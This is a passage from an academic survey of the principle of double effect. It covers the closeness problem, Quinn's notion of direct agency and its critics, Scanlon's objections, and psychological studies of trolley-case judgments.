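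Two of their examples make this easier to believe. A woman with an uncontrollable stutter testifies at her brother's trial. She always stutters when she speaks, so the stutter is part of what she does and not a later result of it, but she is trying her best not to stutter. A farmer castrates his male calves to make them fat and manageable. He knows that this sterilises them, but their sterility is no use to him, and he would keep some of them fertile for breeding if that paid better.

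The stutter is also a problem for FitzPatrick's rule about constitution. In the circumstances, the woman's speaking seems to constitute her stuttering, and she knows it. But it would be perverse to conclude that she intends the stutter, which distracts the jury and makes it harder to help her brother.

Finnis and colleagues describe the craniotomy as an operation to reduce the size of the child's head so that the surgeon can remove the child from the birth canal. The surgeon would do the same thing if the child had already died, whereas nobody would perform an elective abortion on a child who was already dead. They take this as a sign that the two proposals are different, even if the physical procedures look the same. They say that a surgeon who understood this could truthfully declare, "No way do I intend to kill the baby."

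Finnis and colleagues reach this conclusion while holding that it is always gravely wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. They also oppose capital punishment, and hold that even a soldier may use lethal force only if he doesn't intend to kill. In 1884 and 1889 the Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, ruled that Catholic institutions could not safely teach that craniotomy was permissible. Finnis and colleagues read this as practical guidance rather than a verdict on the operation itself, so they don't think the Church had already condemned it as intentional killing.

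They criticise older Catholic moralists for treating every cause of a good effect as a means to it. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade, for example, his body absorbs the shrapnel that would have killed his comrades. The destruction of his body saves them, but he chooses only to use it as a shield, not to be destroyed.

### What forbids the other killings

If so many deaths are side effects, a rule against intentional killing can't forbid all the killings it seemed to cover. Finnis and colleagues rely on other moral requirements, especially fairness. They discuss a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths are no part of his proposal, so he doesn't intend them. But he is willing to cause them, and his act is gravely wrong.

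They say something similar about a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb. The cancer is growing slowly, and waiting a few weeks would save the child without putting the mother at much greater risk. The child's death is still a side effect, but the operation is unjust to the child. An unintended killing can even be worse than an intended one. A hospital doctor who lets a patient die because he has left to close a profitable business deal may be guiltier than a shopkeeper who kills a mobster for extorting money from her.

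This approach leaves open whether a craniotomy is fair to the child. Finnis and colleagues set that question aside, though they point out that in the emergency they have in mind, the child is expected to die whatever anyone does. Fairness could also explain why it matters in Foot's cave whether the stuck man would otherwise drown with the explorers or be rescued. A rule about intention leaves this difference out because the explorers intend the same thing in both cases, yet they ask far more of him if he would otherwise be rescued.

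### Can agents choose their own descriptions?

Porter (1996), in *"Direct" and "Indirect" in Grisez's Moral Theory*, objects that this account of intention has no objective basis. Older moralists could check an agent's story against the order of causes and effects. Without such a check, Porter argues, an agent could describe her intention by whatever good purpose she had and call the harm a side effect. Porter suspects that Grisez first decides which acts are wrong and then uses the distinction to justify his verdicts.

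Finnis and colleagues reply that a good purpose is only part of a proposal. If someone hastens her elderly mother's death to inherit before the money runs out, she can't describe her action as only protecting her inheritance, because that leaves out the means she chose. They also insist that there is a fact about what a person has chosen, even if nobody else can discover it. If a shopkeeper bluffs that she will kill the next robber, then sees a young man reach into his coat and shoots at his shoulder but hits his heart, a jury may well conclude that she carried out her threat, even though she was only trying to stop him.

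This answers the charge that people can choose their intentions at will. It doesn't settle how much the surgeon's means include, because that question remains even if he is entirely honest. Grisez describes the proposal in two ways, and Finnis and colleagues treat the descriptions as equivalent. In one, the surgeon alters the child's physical dimensions and removes him, and in the other, he empties and crushes the child's head so that he can remove it. Crushing a living child's head sounds like an intended injury, even if the death is a side effect, whereas altering his dimensions doesn't. If the descriptions are equivalent, the surgeon can't use the milder one to avoid the question that Cavanaugh raises about grave bodily harm.

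Finnis and colleagues could answer that surgeons often do things that are destructive in themselves, such as stopping a patient's heart. But a heart surgeon does this to help that same patient, unlike a surgeon who performs a craniotomy. That difference may affect whether the craniotomy is fair, though on their view it doesn't affect what the surgeon intends.

Long, in *Regarding the Nature of the Object of the Moral Act*, thinks that their account leaves too much of the physical act out of the proposal. He argues that an account of what someone chooses must always include the essential matter of the act, just as the definition of a human being includes flesh and bones in general, though not any particular person's. An essay in Public Discourse objects that on a "Cartesian" view, the agent constructs the means by introspection, regardless of the natural and social facts about human behaviour.

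Chappell (2013) holds in *What have I done?* that intentions are normally public. We can see that a cat means to catch a bird, and a man's friends may realise what he intends before he admits it to himself. If someone knowingly crushes and cuts off a baby's head, any competent observer can see that he intends to kill the baby. Chappell thinks we should judge what people intend from our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, not from foresight, probability or a theory of closeness.

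Chappell also warns that absolutists who accept Grisez's description of the craniotomy will have to accept worse excuses. An abortionist could say she is only clearing an obstacle from the womb. The man who bombed Nagasaki could say he was ending the war by pressing a button, and a concentration camp guard could say he was keeping his job by mixing chemicals.

Finnis and colleagues have a good answer to the first two. In an elective abortion, they say, the child's death is the point of the operation. Pressing a button doesn't end a war unless something happens to a city, so the bomber's description leaves out his means. The guard's case is harder. He may care only about his wages, and he might be just as happy if the gas turned out to be harmless and nobody noticed. On the narrow account he could then say that he doesn't intend the deaths. Finnis and colleagues could still condemn him for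 a monstrous injustice, but many people would find it incredible that he isn't also an intentional killer.

Under Chappell's own criterion, the guard and the surgeon would count as intending the harm. But the criterion relies on what people ordinarily count as killing. If their moral views influence what they count, the criterion can't provide the independent reason that the principle of double effect needs.

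If the narrow account is right, an appeal to fairness also has to explain why Bennett's bomber acts unfairly and the tactical bomber doesn't. Neither intends the civilians' deaths, and both kill ten thousand of them in trying to win a war, so the difference can't lie in an intention to kill, the number of victims or the good at stake. A more promising explanation is that Bennett's bomber needs something to happen to the civilians for his plan to work, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if they weren't there.

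## Can the principle be restated so that the harm need not be intended?

Quinn rewrote the principle of double effect so that it depends on whether an agent's plan involves the people he harms. He holds it against Bennett's bomber that the bomber deliberately involves the civilians in his plan and that they die from it. Quinn doesn't try to show that the bomber intends anyone's death.

Quinn calls this *direct agency*. In paraphrase, an agent harms people by direct agency when:

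1. he deliberately involves them in something,
2. he does so to further his purpose by way of their involvement, and
3. the harm comes to them, at least in part, from that involvement.

In harmful *indirect agency*, either the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn holds that, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a large enough benefit could still justify direct agency.

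Bennett's bomber intends his bombs to hit the civilians, the explorers intend to blast the man's body out of the exit, and the doctor intends to crush the child's skull. They may all be right that nobody's death is part of their plan, but what they intend for their victims is what kills them. The tactical bomber, by contrast, intends nothing for the factory's neighbours. Quinn can distinguish him from the others without a closeness criterion, because he doesn't require the harm to be useful, or to be especially close to what is useful.

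Quinn also applies the distinction to a shortage of medical resources. In one version, doctors treat the patients they can cure most easily and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to study the disease, and expect to do as much good in the long run. Only the second group needs the untreated patients for its plan, but Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't separate the two groups. The first doctors can also give a reason for acting when asked why they aren't treating these patients, namely "to save our resources for the others".

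According to Quinn, direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. In a passage that Fischer and colleagues quote, he writes that such an agent sees his victims as "material to be strategically shaped or framed by his agency". The idea comes loosely from Kant. If people would have to sacrifice their lives, bodies or freedom to serve a goal, they should normally serve it only voluntarily. The tactical bomber may give his victims' lives too little weight, but his plan does not involve using them.

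### Using people and removing them

This rationale fits the terror bomber better than the explorers, who would have been glad if the man had stayed at home. Quinn therefore distinguishes agents who exploit their victims from agents who eliminate an obstacle. The terror bomber benefits from the civilians' presence, while the doctor who performs a craniotomy only removes something in the way. This may be why many people react differently to the two cases.

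The explorers still meet Quinn's definition of direct agency, but they treat the man as an obstacle to their purposes rather than as available for them. A Kantian could object that his body isn't theirs to move, but that is a different objection from the one about using people, so Quinn's rationale explains only part of what his definition covers.

Quinn thinks that if we have to shoot through hostages to stop a criminal, we don't directly intend to harm them, because we would have fired the same way if they hadn't been there. He also warns that his principle should make us more reluctant to engage in direct agency, not more tolerant of indirect agency.

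The same reasoning causes trouble in the case Quinn credits to Lewis, where an explosion over a city convinces the enemy before anyone dies. Quinn says this bomber involves the civilians by exploding his bombs near them. But the bomber would have dropped them in the same way if the residents had secretly left, so it is hard to see how their involvement serves his purpose. Fischer and colleagues add a variation in which an optical illusion convinces the enemy during the plane's final approach, when the bombing has become automatic and irreversible. This bomber doesn't need an explosion near anybody, so Quinn apparently has to call his agency indirect, though the raid seems just as hard to justify as the one in Lewis's case.

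Quinn's definition also covers acts that defenders of double effect wanted to allow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, and a surgeon attempts a dangerous operation to save a patient. If the patient dies, the surgeon can't deny that the operation she intended contributed to the death. Quinn could answer that the soldier volunteers and the patient consents. That is a good answer, but it makes these acts permissible because of consent and not because the harm is a side effect.

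### Jack, Sam and the coffeehouse

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition misclassifies cases. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is sitting nearby. To get rid of him, Jack makes up a story about music at the coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver hits and kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something, Sam's departure served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result. Jack even violated one of Sam's rights by lying to him. This is direct agency under Quinn's definition, although Jack aimed at nothing worse than getting Sam to leave.

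Quinn can answer that his principle concerns only harms the agent foresees. Fischer and colleagues therefore change the story so that Jack knows drunk drivers are racing on the road and expects one of them to kill Sam. Jack's conduct is now appalling and still counts as direct agency. But they think his plan has the same structure as the tactical bomber's, because Sam's death is of no use to him.

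A tighter reading of the definition would make Jack's agency indirect. On this reading, agency is direct only if the harm comes from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. Jack benefits from Sam's absence from the library, but Sam dies because of where he drives, and Jack could have sent him somewhere safe.

But Fischer and colleagues show that the tighter reading also excuses Bennett's bomber. He benefits from the civilians' *seeming* dead, and they are harmed because he makes them seem dead by killing them. With good enough special effects, he could have produced the same appearance without harming them. If Quinn replies that hitting the civilians with a blast is a further means in the bomber's plan, then sending Sam out to drive is also a further means in Jack's plan. To separate the two cases, Quinn has to say how tightly the useful part of the involvement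 must be connected to the harmful part, which is Foot's question about closeness again.

He could instead keep the looser reading and accept that Jack's agency is direct. This seems less of a problem than Fischer and colleagues suggest. The tactical bomber has no plans for the factory's neighbours, whereas Jack plans to get Sam to leave and does so by tricking him onto a road where he expects Sam to die.

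### Mary and the bomb

Fischer and colleagues also attack the claim that direct agency is harder to justify. In each of three cases, we save valuable library books from a bomb, knowing that Mary will very probably die. She knows nothing about the bomb, and we could have saved the books without her, for example by using a robot.

- **Bomb Remover 1.** The bomb is in a black box next to the books. We ask Mary to fetch the box, and it explodes when she has carried it far enough away.
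- **Bomb Remover 2.** We ask Mary to put the books into a steel case, though the bomb is about to go off beside them. She forgets what we asked, leaves the case on the floor and carries the bomb away. It kills her, and the books survive.
- **Bomb Remover 3.** Mary is working at the far end of the library. We carry the bomb over to her table and run.

The first case is direct agency. The second is indirect because we intended Mary to pack the books and she never did, so what we intended for her can't have contributed to her death. The third is indirect because Mary's presence at the table is no use to us. On Quinn's principle, our conduct is therefore easier to justify in the second and third cases than in the first. But it is absurd that our conduct in the second case should be easier to justify only because Mary got confused.

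A defender of Quinn might say that we intended to involve Mary in *saving the books*, and that she did save them. But then we need a rule for how broadly to describe what we intended, and Quinn wanted to avoid questions of that kind. It would be better to judge agents by the involvement they plan rather than the involvement that occurs. This would also fix the case of a terror bomber who aims at a school but misses and destroys a hospital. Quinn's definition counts his agency as indirect too.

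Bomb Remover 3 is a weaker objection than it looks. Saving some books could not justify any of these killings, and it is hard to compare how far each falls short of being justified. Suppose the bomb threatens five people instead of the books. Anyone who accepts turning a trolley from five people towards one has reason to accept moving the bomb from the five to Mary's table, but they could still object to tricking Mary into carrying it. The contrast between the first and third cases may then favour Quinn.

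The attack on his rationale is harder to answer. Fischer and colleagues point out that the tactical bomber's victims didn't volunteer either. If lack of consent makes it wrong to harm people for our purposes, it should count equally against harming them as a side effect. They think our treatment of Mary in the third case is so objectionable partly *because* her death serves no purpose. But they concede that they have only shifted the burden of argument onto Kantian defenders of the principle.

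Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that Quinn's rationale rules out some of the acts that the principle was meant to allow. On that rationale, the wrong lies in an agent's objectionable reasons for intending harm, but people can do permissible things for the same reasons.

### Connecting the intended effect to the harm

McMahan thinks Quinn's proposal is promising and offers what he calls a friendly revision. He starts with a case in which you ask your wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up your car windows. Lightning has a one-in-a-million chance of striking him, and it does. You deliberately involved him in your plan and he died as a result, so this looks like direct agency. So does summoning someone for jury duty, since that restricts her liberty.

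Quinn saw that his definition was too broad, so he limited his principle to acts that would violate a right regardless of what the agent intended. On this view, intention makes the violation of a right worse but can't by itself make an act wrong. The restricted principle therefore doesn't apply to the request to your uncle or the jury summons.

McMahan objects that Quinn's principle is too permissive. Suppose you send your uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him, because you will inherit his fortune. Your hope doesn't change the request or the risk to him, so if sending him out would otherwise violate no right, it still violates none. In another of McMahan's cases, a passer-by is ready to give first aid to an accident victim, despite a slight risk of catching a fatal disease. She then notices his organ donor card and leaves him to die because two of her friends need transplants. If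 she could have refused because of the risk without violating his rights, Quinn's principle gives no special reason to object when she refuses for the sake of his organs.

Quinn replies that a bad reason for not helping can't create a duty to help. McMahan agrees but says this misses the point, because the passer-by may be free to leave the man without being free to leave him *for this reason*.

McMahan therefore drops the restriction and builds the connection with harm into the definition. An act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent means to affect or involve a person in her plans, and strictly intends at least one of the following:

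1. an effect that is itself bad for that person,
2. an effect that she believes is bad for that person under another description, or
3. an effect that she believes is enough, in the circumstances, to cause that person significant harm or a high probability of it.

Bennett's bomber falls under the third clause, since he intends his bombs to land on the civilians and believes that this will kill them. The tactical bomber doesn't, because he intends no effect on the civilians. Mary's mistake in Bomb Remover 2 no longer matters, because the definition concerns what agents intend, not what happens. The definition excludes the innocent request to your uncle because the risk is tiny, but it covers the malicious one because you intend to expose him to danger, which McMahan counts as bad for him in itself.

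Jury duty still fits the definition, so McMahan adds *nullifiers*, which cancel the usual significance of intention. They include the victim's consent, the victim's guilt, and the fact that what we intend for someone is her duty. For McMahan, the woman who fires a flame-thrower at her attacker engages in direct agency whether or not she intends his death, and his guilt makes her act permissible. FitzPatrick's rule was harsher on her than on the woman with the knife, but McMahan can treat them alike because both intend an injury they believe will be fatal.

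The revision still has problems. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine to relieve pain intends the drug to enter the patient's body and believes that it will kill him. Under the third clause, this is direct agency, just as it is when a doctor gives the drug to cause death, so the principle no longer distinguishes the two doctors in the way its defenders wanted. It also seems not to cover Johnston's bombers, who need only an explosion on a screen and, strictly speaking, intend no effect on any person.

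McMahan's definition, like Quinn's, requires the agent to intend an effect *on a person*. In *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, Pruss (2020) describes a callous doctor who intends only to rearrange some molecules so that he can remove them. The molecules make up a child, but he would do the same if the child were already dead. Similarly, the explorers intend only to disperse a cloud of molecules. FitzPatrick's rule about constitution would connect the molecules to the person, but if we accept that rule, we can use it to solve the original problem without Quinn's account.

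In another post from the same month, Pruss suggests a way to keep the strict account of intention. A murderer has to intend something like a killing, but he need only *know* that his victim is innocent. The rule against murder thus has one part about what the agent intends and another about what he knows, and we can make the first part less demanding. The callous doctor would then break the rule because he intends to crush a certain lump of matter and knows that the lump is a living child's head.

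A commenter on Pruss's post about Quinn proposed that it is wrongful homicide to change matter that you know makes up an innocent person's body, in a way that you know is lethal. Pruss replied with a case in which an innocent but deluded stranger is about to shoot your relative, and the stranger is so frail that pushing his arm aside will kill him. The commenter suggested excluding actions that wouldn't harm a healthy person, which Pruss thought might be the most promising approach. The rule still relies on a connection between matter and bodies, but that connection is much clearer than closeness, since there is no doubt whose head the doctor is crushing.

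### What a successful plan accomplishes

Pruss had earlier proposed a different revision for his zoo case, in which you shoot the zookeeper because he is the first mammal you see. You *intend* only to shoot a mammal, but Pruss argues that we should look at what you *accomplish*. An accomplishment is something in the world that fulfils part of your plan. Unlike intending, accomplishing doesn't depend on descriptions, so if you accomplish one thing and it is identical with another, you accomplish the other too.

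His principle is that an action is intrinsically wrong on account of a basic evil if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. A basic evil is something bad in itself, not merely because of what it leads to. In the zoo, your plan succeeds when the mammal dies. The mammal's death is the zookeeper's death, so you accomplish the death of a human being. The tactical bomber's plan succeeds when his bombs explode. The explosion causes the civilians' deaths, but a cause is never identical with its effect, so the deaths don't fulfil his plan and he doesn't accomplish them.

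On this view, someone can do wrong without being to blame. In Pruss's example, Fred gasses a noisy mammal next door. He thinks it is a rat, though he doesn't care what it is, but it is actually his neighbour Jennifer. He has accomplished her death, which was wrong, but if his mistake was innocent he isn't guilty of murder. A would-be murderer who misses doesn't accomplish a death, so Pruss adds a separate rule that it is wrong to try to do what it would be wrong to accomplish. He thinks it is correct to explain the wrongness of attempts by the wrongness of what is attempted, because attempted murder is wrong because of what murder does to its victim.

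The principle doesn't cover every case of closeness. Someone who throws a man in front of a trolley needs the man's body to absorb the trolley's energy. The absorption causes his death, so by Pruss's reasoning it isn't identical with the death, and the death isn't an accomplishment. The explorers could say the same about blasting a body out of the way. Pruss answers that such agents do accomplish that an innocent person is in grave danger, which is typically wrong without the person's consent. A driver who turns the trolley onto a side track accomplishes only that it takes that track, which is dangerous only given the further fact that somebody is standing there.

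Pruss now relies on two principles, and the one about danger serves much the same purpose as Quinn's. Both need a way to tell when two accomplishments are identical, and Pruss leaves that question open. He recognises that if we distinguished accomplishments as finely as propositions, the principle would permit almost everything. The terror bomber could then say he accomplished only that the civilians seemed dead.

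### A right not to be used

Nelkin and Rickless keep Quinn's distinction but justify it differently. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* they call Quinn's rationale a "dependent right" rationale, because his principle applies only where the agent already violates some other right. They defend an "independent right" rationale instead. If people have an independent right against harmful direct agency, McMahan's accident victim could have a complaint against the passer-by who wants his organs, even if he had no right to her help.

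Their principle applies only when achieving a good requires that somebody be harmed, the harm is the least serious one possible, and the agent foresees it. These conditions exclude several of the cases that troubled Quinn. In the original story Jack doesn't foresee Sam's death, and in the library case we could have sent a robot.

The foundation is harder to defend. If people have an independent right against harmful involvement in other people's plans, jurors seem to have it too, and Nelkin and Rickless can't limit it to acts that violate some other right, as Quinn did. They could adopt something like McMahan's nullifiers, but then consent, guilt and duty would explain much of the moral difference between cases. Their conditions also don't help with Johnston's bombers or Pruss's molecules, because those cases concern the distinction between direct and indirect agency itself.

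The legal philosopher Victor Tadros thinks we can identify wrongful intentions without a closeness criterion, as the title of his *Wrongful Intentions without Closeness* (2015) suggests. In his earlier book *The Ends of Harm*, he defended a *means principle*. *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, by Walen, summarises it as the principle that it is impermissible, with limited exceptions, to use another person as a means. On Tadros's interpretation, we use someone as a means when we form plans or intentions in which that person serves as a tool for our ends. Bennett's bomber plans to use the civilians in this way, whether or not he intends their deaths.

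Walen objects to making wrongdoing depend on the agent's motivation. The means principle also has difficulty with cases in which the victim is an obstacle. Suppose one person pushes a man off a bridge so that his body will stop a trolley, and another pushes him off because he is blocking the way to the brake. Only the first uses the man as a tool, but it is hard to believe that the second needs a much weaker justification. The explorers in Foot's cave are in the second person's position, so if the principle covers only the use of people as tools, it doesn't prohibit the killing.

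### Does intention affect what we may do?

All these revisions assume that what an agent plans for other people affects what she may do. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects that assumption in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), and Wołk (2025) sets out his argument in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Scanlon separates an act's permissibility from its meaning and from the agent's blameworthiness. An act is permissible if it conforms to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Its meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of her willingness to do it for her reasons. Scanlon thinks that intentions usually matter to meaning and blame but not to permissibility.

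In one of Scanlon's examples, taken from Thomson, a dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. Scanlon finds it implausible that the doctor may give the drug if she intends it to relieve the pain, but not if she intends to relieve the pain by ending the patient's life. In a version of Thomson's objection about the pilot, an air force commander asks the prime minister whether a planned raid on a munitions plant is permissible. The raid would also kill civilians and so weaken support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that it depends on what the commander intends.

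Scanlon can explain why the principle of double effect seemed attractive. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how people decide. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, an intention to harm doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but it can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. In McMahan's example, this means you may ask your wealthy uncle to close the car windows even if you hope the lightning strikes, though you are contemptible for hoping it. McMahan thinks the intention transforms the morality of the action, but when the risk is one in a million, it is at least as plausible that the intention changes only what we should think of you.

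Kershnar and Kelly reach a similar conclusion by arguing that if people have stringent moral rights, the principle of double effect is false or unimportant as an account of which acts are permissible. Intention may still affect how blameworthy or virtuous the agent is.

The closeness problem strengthens Scanlon's case. An ordinary terror bomber and Bennett's bomber drop the same bombs on the same people for the same goal. On the strict account, only the ordinary terror bomber intends to kill, but few people would think Bennett's bomber has a better justification. If intentions are that fine-grained, it is hard to see why so much should depend on them. For Scanlon, the explorers' excuse fails even if it is true, because it does not affect whether they may light the fuse.

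This argument doesn't affect Quinn or McMahan, because on their accounts both bombers engage in direct agency. Scanlon has to argue against them with cases like the prime minister's, where one raid could serve either purpose.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that such cases rest on a misunderstanding of the role of intention in the principle. He distinguishes a type of act from a token, one person's performance of it on one occasion, so that permissibility doesn't depend on a particular agent's character. One way to develop this idea is to ask whether some acceptable plan would justify the raid. If destroying the plant is worth the civilian deaths, the prime minister may approve the raid, whatever the commander secretly wants. But an unacceptable plan would fit the same raid, so defenders of FitzPatrick's view have to explain why the acceptable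 plan determines whether the raid is permissible. And if the commander's actual intention makes no difference, FitzPatrick has conceded much of what Scanlon argued for.

Wołk reports Wedgwood's complaint that Scanlon doesn't distinguish intention from motivation, which also includes desires, emotions and beliefs. Wołk answers that Scanlon had discussed motivation in an earlier book. Wedgwood's distinction still helps explain the prime minister case. Asking about the commander's intentions sounds absurd partly because it sounds like asking about his feelings. But the prime minister could sensibly ask what the commander will do if the civilians leave before the raid. The answer could show whether the commander's plan depends on their presence, and might well affect whether the prime minister should approve it.

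Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen compares a terror bomber and a tactical bomber who would make the same profit from their raids. The terror bomber ignores the profit and wants only to end the war and save lives, while the tactical bomber cares only about the profit. According to Wołk, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Scanlon's explanations of such cases are ad hoc and less unified than the principle of double effect. Wołk replies that contractualists expect moral principles to have exceptions and don't need a single rule to explain them all.

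Moschella argues that Scanlon and other critics have taken the principle out of the natural law theory that gives it its point. On its own it seems puzzling, as Newton's second law would to someone who knew no other physics. In her theory, choosing something sets a person's will on it and so shapes her character, in a way that accepting a side effect doesn't. We also control what we choose but only partly control what follows, so it makes sense for the strictest rules to govern our choices. Wołk objects that medical and military codes use the principle without the theory. This shows that people can apply the principle without the theory, but they may still need the theory to justify it.

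Her defence also depends on the narrow account of intention that Finnis, Grisez and Boyle use. If Bennett's bomber intends only that the civilians seem dead, her explanation of why intentional killing is wrong doesn't apply to him. She would need another objection, such as unfairness.

Wołk concludes that Scanlon's criticism is valid only against an absolutist version of the principle, on which intention alone settles whether an act is permissible. This seems too narrow, because the prime minister's reply would be just as strange if the commander's intention only changed how many deaths the raid could justify.

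Scanlon still has to explain why tactical bombing can be permissible when terror bombing isn't. As Wołk presents Scanlon's view, an exception allows force in war for a direct military benefit, and it covers only the tactical bomber. But breaking the enemy's morale may shorten a war as effectively as destroying a factory, so Scanlon needs a reason not to count it as a direct military benefit.

*Objective Double Effect* restates the principle without relying on anybody's intentions. On this version, benefits to some people count less strongly in favour of an act if they come from harming others. The deaths beside the factory contribute nothing to the benefit of destroying it, whereas terror bombing produces its benefit through what it does to the civilians. Yet Bennett can ask whether the surrender results from the civilians' deaths or only from their seeming to be dead, and in Johnston's case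 it results from an explosion on a screen. A principle about causes therefore also needs a way to tell whether a benefit comes from a harm or only from something very close to it.

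## How do ordinary people decide what was intended?

Philosophers test their rules about intention against judgments about cases, and they usually assume that most people share those judgments. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1990s, mainly with stories about runaway trains, because they can change one detail of such a story and keep the rest the same.

In daily life we have to work out what people intend from what they do. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) imagine that you raise your hand and hit someone who has suddenly got up from her chair. People may blame you more if you wanted to hit her than if you only wanted to show that you were keen to answer a question. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe inferences about the wrongdoer's own mind as the best-studied way that reading minds affects moral judgment. In the train stories, though, everybody knows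 that the agent wants to save lives, and it remains unclear how much of the harm is part of his plan.

### Four runaway trains

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put four of these stories to about 5,000 visitors to a website:

- **Switch.** Denise is on a train whose brakes have failed. She can let it kill five people on the track ahead, or turn it onto a side track where it will kill one.
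- **Footbridge.** Frank can stop a runaway train from killing five people only by shoving a large man off a bridge into its path.
- **Loop.** Ned can turn the train onto a side track that rejoins the main one. A man is standing there, and his body will slow the train enough for the five to escape.
- **Man in front.** Oscar can turn the train onto the same side track, but this time a heavy object will slow it. A man is standing in front of the object, and the train will kill him.

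For 2,646 people, the first story was about either Denise or Frank. Of those who read about Denise, 89% thought it was permissible for her to turn the train, while 11% of those who read about Frank thought it was permissible for him to shove the man. Another 2,612 people judged the other pair, and 56% thought it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch, compared with 72% for Oscar. Both differences appeared in every age, religious, education and gender group that was large enough to test.

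The gap between Denise and Frank is huge, but it is a poor test of the principle of double effect. Frank uses the man's death or injury, or something close to it, but he also lays hands on him and puts him in a danger he wasn't in before. Ned and Oscar are a better test because both throw a switch, but only Ned needs the train to hit somebody.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tried to separate the effect of using a victim as a means from the effect of touching him. Their 332 participants rated actions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one set of stories, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar to slow it down. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man onto the side track. A third man pushes the victim by hand. Participants rated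 Dennis's action half a point higher than Evan's. They rated Evan's more than a full point higher than the third man's, so in this set touching the victim mattered about twice as much as using him.

Participants also judged the intended harm more severely in the other five pairs that varied intention, but the difference was 0.3 points or less in four of the six pairs. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, later called the effect "Lilliputian even by the forgiving standards of social psychology". The effect is real, but many people barely distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm.

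### Verdicts without reasons

People who distinguish intended from foreseen effects can rarely explain how they do it. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reports three experiments with 125 people. The participants largely agreed about which actions were permissible but gave widely different reasons, and they often seemed puzzled when a small change of wording reversed their verdict.

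Cushman and colleagues asked people to justify having judged two matched stories differently. They accepted a justification if it named any real difference between the stories that could account for the verdicts. Some people instead said they must have pressed the wrong button. The researchers accepted 81% of justifications when the stories differed in whether someone acted or failed to act, 60% when they differed in physical contact, and only 32% when they differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

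Hauser and colleagues had more trouble with the loop cases. When people saw Ned's and Oscar's stories in one session, fewer than 6% judged them differently, probably because the two look so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one story and showed them the other, on average twenty weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 condemned Ned and excused Oscar. The researchers discarded answers that were blank or added facts to the story, and only three of the remaining 23 justifications were adequate.

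John Mikhail explains such results by comparing morality with grammar. Most speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. In *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007), he argues that people judge trolley cases as lawyers would, by applying a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect, though they never learned either rule explicitly. He and his colleagues model how people represent an action as a tree of act descriptions, adapted from Goldman, who counted moving the queen and giving checkmate as separate acts.

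People's failure to justify their verdicts is consistent with both this theory and its rivals. If people can't say which rule they follow, researchers have to infer it from the pattern of their verdicts, and other rules might produce the same pattern.

### Does Frank intend any harm?

Simon Fitzpatrick (2014) raises a more basic difficulty in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*. (He is not the William FitzPatrick who defends the rule about constitution.) On the strict account, Frank intends the man to be in front of the train and intends this to stop it, since both effects help explain why he pushes. But he doesn't intend the man's injuries, because they play no part in that explanation, and he would be delighted if the man got up unhurt.

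If people attributed intentions as the strict account does, they would see the harm as a side effect in both the footbridge case and the switch case. The principle of double effect would then give them no reason to treat the two cases differently. Other things being equal, their strong disapproval of Frank would be evidence against their using the principle.

Mikhail might answer that people need only see a battery as intended, not an injury or a death. Frank certainly intends the train to hit the man. This answer resembles Cavanaugh's suggestion that an intention to do grave bodily harm is enough to condemn the craniotomy, and it has the same weakness. Frank needs the man's bulk to slow the train, but he doesn't need the collision to be harmful. Simon Fitzpatrick complains that even Mikhail's very detailed theory stipulates which effects count as intended and gives no general rule for deciding.

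Psychologists have one advantage here over moral philosophers. They need to know how people *attribute* intentions, and it doesn't matter to them whether those attributions are correct. A closeness criterion that fails as philosophy could still describe what goes on in people's heads. Simon Fitzpatrick therefore takes three philosophical accounts and treats each as a hypothesis about how people think:

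1. *Closeness.* People see a harm as intended if they think the intended means constitutes it, as in William FitzPatrick's rule.
2. *Causal sequence.* People see a harm as intended if they think the agent wants it as an end or believes it lies on the causal path to his end. This comes from Lawrence Masek. Simon Fitzpatrick files it under "strict" accounts because it depends on the agent's own beliefs and desires, but it is broader than the strict account that excuses the explorers.
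3. *Direct agency.* People ask whether the agent had to involve the victim to achieve his goal, and don't need to decide whether he intended the harm. This adapts Quinn's theory.

All three versions imply that Frank acts wrongly and Denise doesn't, but they differ on Oscar's case, which is less famous. The train hits the man before it reaches the heavy object, so his injury is part of the causal sequence that saves the five, and the causal sequence version implies that Oscar intends it. The other two versions imply that Oscar doesn't act wrongly, and 72% of the people Hauser and colleagues asked excused him.

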